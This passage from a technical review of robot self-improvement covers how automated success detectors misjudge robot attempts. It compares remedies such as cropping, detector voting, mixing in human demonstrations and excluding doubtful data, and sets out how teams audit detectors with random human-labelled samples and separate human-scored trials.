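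Cropping raised mean balanced accuracy on FailBench from 0.773 to 0.797 with Gemini 3 Flash in both roles. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015). The largest gain was 10.7 points, on simulated tasks where the outcome depended on a small object in a wide scene. The score fell by 2 to 4.5 points on three other sources, and rose only from 0.567 to 0.591 on assembly.

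Cropping seems to help by removing distractions. In a test with Gemma as the detector, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping (0.784 against 0.787), while enlarging the crop to full size gave 0.774. Gemma gained less from its own rectangles than from Gemini's, so the quality of the rectangle also matters.

Balanced accuracy does not show how much of the gain came from fewer false acceptances. The RoboFail source contains only failures, so its results give a small hint. After cropping, Gemini caught 15 of the 30 RoboFail failures, down from 17, while Gemma with Gemini's rectangles caught 24, up from 19.

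Navasardyan and colleagues also let the three strongest detectors vote. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 83% of the time. The actual vote scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best detector alone, at about three times the cost. On assembly it scored only 0.55. For any two of these detectors, both are wrong on 24% to 30% of the attempts that at least one gets wrong, compared with about 15% if their errors were independent. This extra overlap helps explain why the vote gained so little.

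Gumbsch and colleagues compared inputs to their frozen VLM on two simulated tasks. Five evenly spaced frames led to better policies than the full video or the final frame alone. Asking the VLM for written reasoning, or showing it a successful demonstration, also made the policies worse.

A camera and another sensor can each supply evidence that the other lacks. In Bedi's simulated tasks, a failed cube transfer changes the load on the arm and therefore the joint speeds, while a peg that stops just beside its socket can barely change the arm's motion. The table shows the precision that results from applying Bedi's measured error rates to the episodes that the crude first check had accepted.

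| Second detector | Cube transfer | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 68% |
| Joint speeds | 97% | 83% |
| Final camera image | 99% | 97% |

For insertion, the joint-speed detector also discarded 19% of the real successes. The noiseless simulator and the scripted controller both make the joint data look more useful than they are. The controller steered towards the peg's true position, so its movements carried information that a learned policy's movements might not. Adding force readings made no measurable difference, though Bedi gives no figures for this. Most robots already provide joint data, which could serve as a simple first check for a missed grasp, but checking where an object was placed needs a camera.

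### Human demonstrations in the mix

Human demonstrations limit the damage by diluting the accepted failures. In the invented near-miss case, a share of 10% or more stopped the near misses from growing. Real systems often use far more. For the lid task, Gumbsch and colleagues drew half of every training batch from demonstrations, and SOAR's policy for all ten scenes was trained with 80% of samples from the original data.

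Demonstrations of other tasks protect against wrong verdicts less than these shares suggest. SOAR's original data did not include most of the objects the robots practised with. Such data can preserve the policy's general skills, but it contains no correct example of putting an unfamiliar object on the plate to counteract a failure that the detector accepted as a success.

In *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), robots started with 25 demonstrations of each task they would practise, then made 20 attempts in each of two rounds. At the reported success rates, those attempts would add about 23 successes, so demonstrations would still make up about half of the successful episodes. However, a person must steer the robot through every new task.

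*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) suggests that a robot's own attempts can sometimes replace expert demonstrations as training data. It compares two policies trained in simulation on equal amounts of data, one on expert demonstrations and one on selected episodes from a robot system's own attempts. Their success rates were within 3 percentage points of each other. However, the system that produced the attempts was already very reliable, succeeding more than 98% of the time in a later round on 30 tasks. When almost every attempt succeeds, even a poor filter passes few failures, so the result is weak evidence about a robot that starts with a 30% success rate.

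None of these studies varied the share of demonstrations while a detector made known mistakes. The argument for mixing in demonstrations is based on the copying model and common practice.

### Weighting episodes or leaving them out

A team can weight each episode by the detector's estimated probability that it succeeded, instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Suppose a well-calibrated detector gives 100 episodes a score of 0.95 and another 100 a score of 0.6. Together they contain about 155 successes and 45 failures. The table compares three ways of using them.

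| Method | Share of training weight on failures | Successes discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all 200 equally | 22.5% | 0 |
| Weight each by its score | 18.5% | 0 |
| Accept only scores above 0.9 | 5% | 60 |

Weighting episodes by the score helps little, because a doubtful episode still counts almost two thirds as much as a confident one. It also doesn't help with near misses that receive high scores.

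In the closest real-robot comparison, Chen and colleagues tested several ways of learning from a mobile robot's attempts at five household tasks. One method weighted each stretch of actions by how far it seemed to advance the task. Another only marked each stretch as good or not, and trained the policy to produce the good kind. The first succeeded in 60.0% of trials and the second in 61.3%, a difference of one trial in 75, while plain imitation of the demonstrations reached 41.3%. The finer weights therefore did no better than a yes-or-no mark. People labelled every outcome, so the experiment did not test whether weighting protects a policy from a detector's false acceptances.

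Leaving out doubtful data has somewhat better support. Chen and colleagues' own method, DGAC, trains on better actions that it generates for moments in failed episodes. It looks for a similar moment in a successful episode and skips the correction if it finds no close enough match. The researchers examined 37 failed episodes, including eight in which the task had become impossible to complete. In those eight, 18% of the frames after the error passed every check and entered training, where they made up about 7% of all corrections. The checks also removed much useful data. Only 24% of frames passed in failures that had strayed far from a successful path but were still recoverable.

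Bad corrections seem to do more harm than missing ones. The policy succeeded in 62.7% of trials without any corrections, 52.0% with corrections chosen at random from the candidates, 48.0% with the candidates that the researchers' models rated worst, and 85.3% with those rated best. Each version had 75 trials, so the gap between 62.7% and 52.0% could be chance, but the results fall in the order one would expect if wrong training examples do damage.

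*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) takes exclusion further. When the policy fails at one stage of a task, the system tries ready-made skills until a judge accepts the repair, then returns control to the policy. The policy trains only on repairs, not on its own actions, which excludes the mistakes that made the repairs necessary but also everything the policy did well by itself. An accepted repair is used only if the judge also finds that the whole task succeeded. If the two verdicts were independent and each let through 20% of failures, only 4% would pass both, but verdicts from the same judge on the same scene probably share errors.

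### Ranking the remedies

The best evidence for a remedy would come from an experiment that changed only that remedy, kept a fallible detector in the loop and measured the policy afterwards. The evidence for rewriting the instruction comes closest to this standard. The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they reduce harm, not by how much they reduce it.

| Rank | Remedy | Did anyone measure its effect on a trained policy? | Main reason for the rank |
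|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stricter acceptance through a rewritten instruction | Yes, on six simulated tasks and one real one | Only the instruction changed, and the policies improved |
| 2 | Cropping to the decisive area | No | A small but statistically clear gain over 2,166 attempts |
| 3 | Camera images to catch what joint data miss | No | A large effect, but in two simulated tasks with one random seed |
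| 4 | Learning from goal pictures instead of instructions | Yes, on real robots | A large gap, most of which existed before practice |
| 5 | Leaving out doubtful data | Partly, with outcomes that people labelled | Bad corrections appeared to be worse than none |
| 6 | Keeping human demonstrations in the mix | Not separately | Support from arithmetic and common practice |
| 7 | Weighting by confidence | Only with a related measure, and with correct outcome labels | No gain over a yes-or-no mark |
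| 8 | A vote among three detectors | No | About two points for three times the cost |

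## How do people keep a detector calibrated as the robot changes?

A test before practice begins shows how a detector handles the failures of one policy in one scene. Each round of retraining changes the policy and the ways it fails. For example, the frozen detector that Guan and colleagues tested in simulation accepted a larger share of hovering cubes as the policy improved.

The scene can also change. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an SO-101 arm with reinforcement learning to push candy and to stow a medicine box, and changed the scene twice during each run. The reward came from an image classifier that recognises one finished task and takes no instruction. During practice, an operator signalled when the robot succeeded. A classifier frozen before practice fell to about 46% agreement with those signals on the candy task and 40% on the medicine box, while guessing would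 give 50% on either task. A classifier that kept learning from the signals finished near 96% and 91%.

The second pair of figures is probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on frames that could also have been in the classifier's training data. Each task also had only one run. In the medicine-box task, the updated classifier dropped to about 65% after a scene change before it recovered, and the policy learned from its outputs in the meantime.

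### An audit for every round

A team can watch for drift in the detector's accuracy by hand-labelling separate random samples of the accepted and rejected episodes from each round. The team can estimate precision from the accepted sample. The rejected sample reveals successes that the detector missed, which the team needs to estimate recall.

To estimate a precision *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

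$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

labelled episodes. For a precision of 90% and a margin of 5 points, *n* is 138, or about 140 in round numbers. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

A team can check that few accepted episodes are failures by reviewing a small random sample of them. If 5% were failures, a sample of 60 would contain none only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). So if a sample of 60 contains no failures, the team can be about 95% confident that no more than roughly 5% of accepted episodes are failures. If the sample contains one failure, it must have 93 episodes to support the same bound. The team should fix the sample size in advance, because adding episodes until the result looks good makes the bound too optimistic. Even a detector with 99% precision often fails this test, since a sample of 60 would contain no failures only 55% of the time.

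Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts in a round and the detector accepts 400. People label 140 of the accepted attempts and 100 of the rejected ones.

| | Episodes | Labelled | Successes among the labelled | Estimated successes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 140 | 126 | 360 |
| Rejected | 600 | 100 | 4 | 24 |

The estimated precision is 90%, and the estimated recall is 360 out of 384, or 94%. The true recall could be between 86% and 97%, because four successes in 100 rejected episodes are consistent with a true success rate of 1.6% to 9.8% among rejected episodes. At five seconds per verdict, the 240 labels take 20 minutes.

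Overall precision can look good even when the detector does badly on one task. If the 140 accepted episodes cover ten tasks equally, each task has 14, and even finding no false successes among those 14 is consistent with a true false-success share of up to 19%. A team can pool several rounds to estimate precision for each task, but it will then notice changes later. Small samples also make it hard to compare rounds. If precision fell from 90% to 80% between two rounds, samples of 140 from each would show a statistically clear drop only about two times in three.

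All of these figures assume random samples, which SOAR's audit apparently lacked.

### Why doubtful episodes need their own pile

People should also review episodes that the detector scores near its threshold. Correcting a label there often improves the detector more than labeling another obvious success. But the team cannot use these episodes to estimate precision, because it chose them for being difficult.

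In the example above, suppose 300 of the 400 accepted episodes score above 0.9, and 291 of those are real successes. The other 100 score between 0.5 and 0.9, and 69 are real successes. Overall precision is 90%, but a team that labelled only the doubtful 100 would report 69%. Weighting can correct for uneven sampling if the team labels a known, random share of every score range, but not if it has no labels for the confident episodes.

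Reviewing only doubtful episodes also misses the detector's confident mistakes, which do the most damage in an improvement loop. Singh and colleagues avoided this by asking a person about the situations their classifier scored highest. Checking a random sample of accepted episodes catches some of these mistakes. A team can also label extra high-scoring episodes for training, as long as it leaves them out of the precision estimate.

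### Retuning on the corrected labels

The team can then add the corrected labels to the data for the next round of fine-tuning. They should hold some back to measure the detector's accuracy, because they can't measure it on episodes the detector has trained on. Zhang and colleagues hold out a quarter of theirs. They deploy an update only if the new classifier's balanced accuracy on that quarter exceeds 92%, and they move the working classifier's weights only a tenth of the way towards the new ones, so that the reward doesn't change abruptly.

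In training their classifier, a frame counts as a success only if the operator confirmed it. Every other frame counts as a provisional failure, even if the classifier had just rewarded the robot for it. Without this rule, a false acceptance could become a training example that makes the classifier more likely to accept the same scene again.

The rule also mislabels some real successes. If the operator forgets to confirm a success, or the classifier reports it first and ends the attempt, the frame enters training as a failure. The classifier therefore becomes too strict, and testing on the held-out quarter does not expose this because its labels have the same errors. Zhang and colleagues accept this because a false acceptance ends the attempt and corrupts the policy's later training. Under changed lighting, their full system succeeded in 93% of candy trials and 73% of medicine-box trials,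 compared with 70% and 47% without the classifier updates. Each version was trained only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

A team that retunes its detector should also keep a fixed set of old labelled episodes, which helps identify the cause of new errors. If the retuned detector does worse than before on the old set, the fine-tuning has probably damaged it. If it does as well as before on the old set but badly on the latest random sample, the robot or the scene has probably changed.

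Some drift affects only the scores, and a team can correct it without fine-tuning. For example, Chen's detector gave low scores on unfamiliar robots. Adding a constant to the gap between the scores for "true" and "false" can raise them all, which changing the temperature cannot do. At a temperature of 1, adding 1 to a gap of −0.5 raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.62. Fitting one constant takes far fewer labels than fine-tuning a model. In the audit above, the team would have to weight the labels first, since it sampled 35% of the accepted episodes but only 17% of the rejected ones.

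### How much labelling real systems needed

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets into trouble. For each task, the operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of other states, which takes around five minutes. These examples train an image classifier that takes no language instruction and supplies the reward. When the classifier wrongly accepts or rejects an attempt, the team may collect more examples of such cases.

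HIL-SERL's classifiers generally scored above 95% on evaluation data, but always answering "no" would score 83% if that data had the same mix as the training examples. The 1,200 training examples come from about 100 seconds of motion, so many are nearly identical, and together they cover only about ten attempts. The classifiers were still good enough for HIL-SERL's policies to reach 100% success on every task, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. Each classifier judged only one task, with a person watching, and the short training period left little time for drift.

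Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, had people judge the outcome of every episode when it trained a policy to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). Raters scored each episode on several aspects of quality, and the team combined the scores into one success label. They then trained a model on these labels to estimate how many steps remained until success, and trained the policy to prefer actions that the model estimated would bring success closer.

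Amin and colleagues collected 300 episodes in each of two rounds for T-shirts and shorts. For boxes, each round had 600 episodes in which the robot worked alone and 360 in which an expert could step in. Labelling those 960 episodes would take 80 minutes at five seconds each, or 16 hours at a minute each. Box assembly has a ten-minute time limit and several criteria, so labelling time depends heavily on how much of each recording the raters watch. Amin and colleagues list their reliance on human labelling as a limitation. In every round, they retrain the policy and the learned model from the original pretrained versions on all the data collected so far, because continuing from the previous round's models risked drift.

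In a fleet, one person can supervise several robots. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), one operator supervised three robot stations that ran 2,520 episodes to test seven policies. Two stations had one SO-101 arm and the third had two. The operator reset each scene by hand and scored the result on a control panel. The developers estimated afterwards that resetting and scoring took about ten seconds per episode, or seven hours in total, not counting the time spent watching. They plan to add automatic resets and a learned model that labels outcomes, so that one person can supervise more stations.

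The table compares these systems with RoboFuME and AutoEval.

| System | What people labelled | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFuME, Yang and colleagues | 50 demonstrations, 50 recordings of undoing the task and fewer than 20 failures, per task | Recording them, then resetting the scene every 15 to 35 episodes |
| AutoEval, Zhou and colleagues | About 1,000 images per scene, about 100 more for testing, and any images the detector got wrong | Under ten minutes to collect the first images, within one to three hours of setup per task |
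| HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues | About 1,200 examples per task, plus extra examples of the classifier's errors | About five minutes, then an operator present during training |
| EvoHIL, Zhang and colleagues | Successes that the operator confirmed during practice | An operator present during training |
| π∗0.6, Amin and colleagues | Every episode, with 300 per round for T-shirts and shorts and 960 for boxes | Raters for every episode, plus resets and some corrections |
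| *ArmnetBench v0.1* | Every test episode, with one of three grades | About ten seconds of active work per episode |

These systems check the detector before using it, have a person present during practice, or don't use a detector's verdict at all. None of them relies on a random sample of accepted episodes from each round, although the 240 labels in the example above are a quarter of what one round of box assembly needed.

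### When people cannot say what happened

An audit checks the detector against human labels, which may be wrong. The one person who labelled Chen's 200 community videos found 65 ambiguous. Some recordings do not show the object or its target, which is common with cameras on the robot's wrist, and others stop before the outcome is clear. Chen did not check whether a second person would have given the same labels, so some of the other 135 may also be open to dispute.

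An audit should report ambiguous episodes instead of dropping them. Suppose that among 140 accepted episodes, people find 112 clear successes, 8 clear failures and 20 they cannot judge. Leaving out the 20 gives a precision of 93%, but the true precision could be anywhere from 80% to 94%, depending on how many of them succeeded. Extra cameras or an operator in the room would narrow this range, while more raters watching the same video might only agree on a guess.

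Rater errors also limit what an audit can show. If a rater gets 5% of successes and 5% of failures wrong, a detector with perfect precision appears to have 95%, and one with 90% appears to have 86%. Having two people label the same episodes separately gives some idea of how often raters make mistakes. Suppose two raters each call 40 out of 100 episodes successes and agree on 90. They would agree on about 52 by chance, so *Cohen's kappa*, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.79. A third rater can settle the disagreements, much as Du and colleagues used a majority vote, but agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, because they may all miss the same gap under a cube.

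Raters often see the same thing but disagree about what the instruction requires. In HIL-SERL's task of inserting a memory card into a computer, success means pushing the card fully into its slot without triggering the lock, so that the card comes out easily for the next attempt. A rater given only the instruction "insert the RAM card" might well reject an unlocked card. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues count a fold as a success only if the robot finishes within 200 seconds, which a picture of the folded clothes can't show. A team therefore needs a written rule for each task that both the raters and the detector use.

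*ArmnetBench v0.1* shows how much such a rule can matter. Its operators could grade an episode "successful", "suboptimal" (the robot reached the goal but finished poorly) or "failure". They graded only 89 of 2,518 episodes suboptimal, but that is 11% of the 779 in which the robot reached the goal. A detector that accepted exactly these 779 would have a precision of 100% if suboptimal episodes counted as successes and 89% if they didn't. The suboptimal share of episodes that reached the goal ranged from 8% for π0.5, the strongest policy, to 22% for SmolVLA. If raters become more lenient between rounds, an unchanged policy can seem to improve.

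### Trials that the detector never touches

The last safeguard is a regular set of trials in which people choose the tasks and starting positions and score the results, while the detector has no influence on what the robot attempts, when an attempt ends or what enters the training data. Audits cannot replace these trials because an audit covers only the episodes the robot collected while practicing, which may have been unusually easy.

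Trials need consistent conditions. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for tabletop robots, includes a checklist for this. Before each trial, the operator matches the scene to a reference image and confirms which version of the policy is running. Afterwards, the operator scores the recorded final state and checks the score against the task's written rules. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, by contrast, operators did not record where they placed the objects, and they decided when to end an attempt, which the developers say could have affected the failure rates. Hiding which policy is running also helps. Navasardyan and colleagues cite RoboArena, which compared seven policies in 600 double-blind episodes across seven institutions.

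Once the human scores are final, the team can run the detector on the same recordings and compare the two success rates. In terms of the true success rate *s*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*, the gap between the detector's score *q* and the human one is

$$q - s = f(1-s) - (1-r)s$$

If the detector's error rates stay fixed, the gap shrinks and can turn negative as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to accept by mistake and more successes to miss. For a detector with *r* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, the gap is 12.5 points at a true success rate of 30%, 5 points at 60% and −2.5 points at 90%.

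If the detector's score rises faster than the human score, and the gap between them widens, this is a warning that the detector's error rates have changed. The most likely cause is that the remaining failures are ones it tends to accept, as in the invented near-miss loop. If the human score falls while the detector's keeps rising, the policy is learning to pass the detector's check at the expense of the task. If people count many more successes than the detector does, the detector is probably rejecting successful episodes, perhaps because a camera has moved or the robot has found a new way to do the task. In each case, the team should stop adding accepted episodes to the training data until it has audited the recent ones.

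Having people and the detector score the same recordings also makes small samples more useful. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that teams typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, which is too few to separate them reliably. Suppose people count 60 successes in 100 trials and the detector counts 70, because it wrongly accepts 12 failures and wrongly rejects 2 successes. If they had scored separate sets of 100 trials, the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. On the same recordings, errors split that unevenly would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

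The trials lose their value as a measurement if the team also uses them to make other decisions. Zhang and colleagues do not document a separate set of trials for choosing which version of each policy to report, so their success rates may be too high. A team that picks its best policy from one set of trials needs a fresh set to measure it. At the ten seconds of active work per episode estimated for *ArmnetBench v0.1*, 100 new trials would take about 17 minutes of an operator's work, plus the robot's running time.
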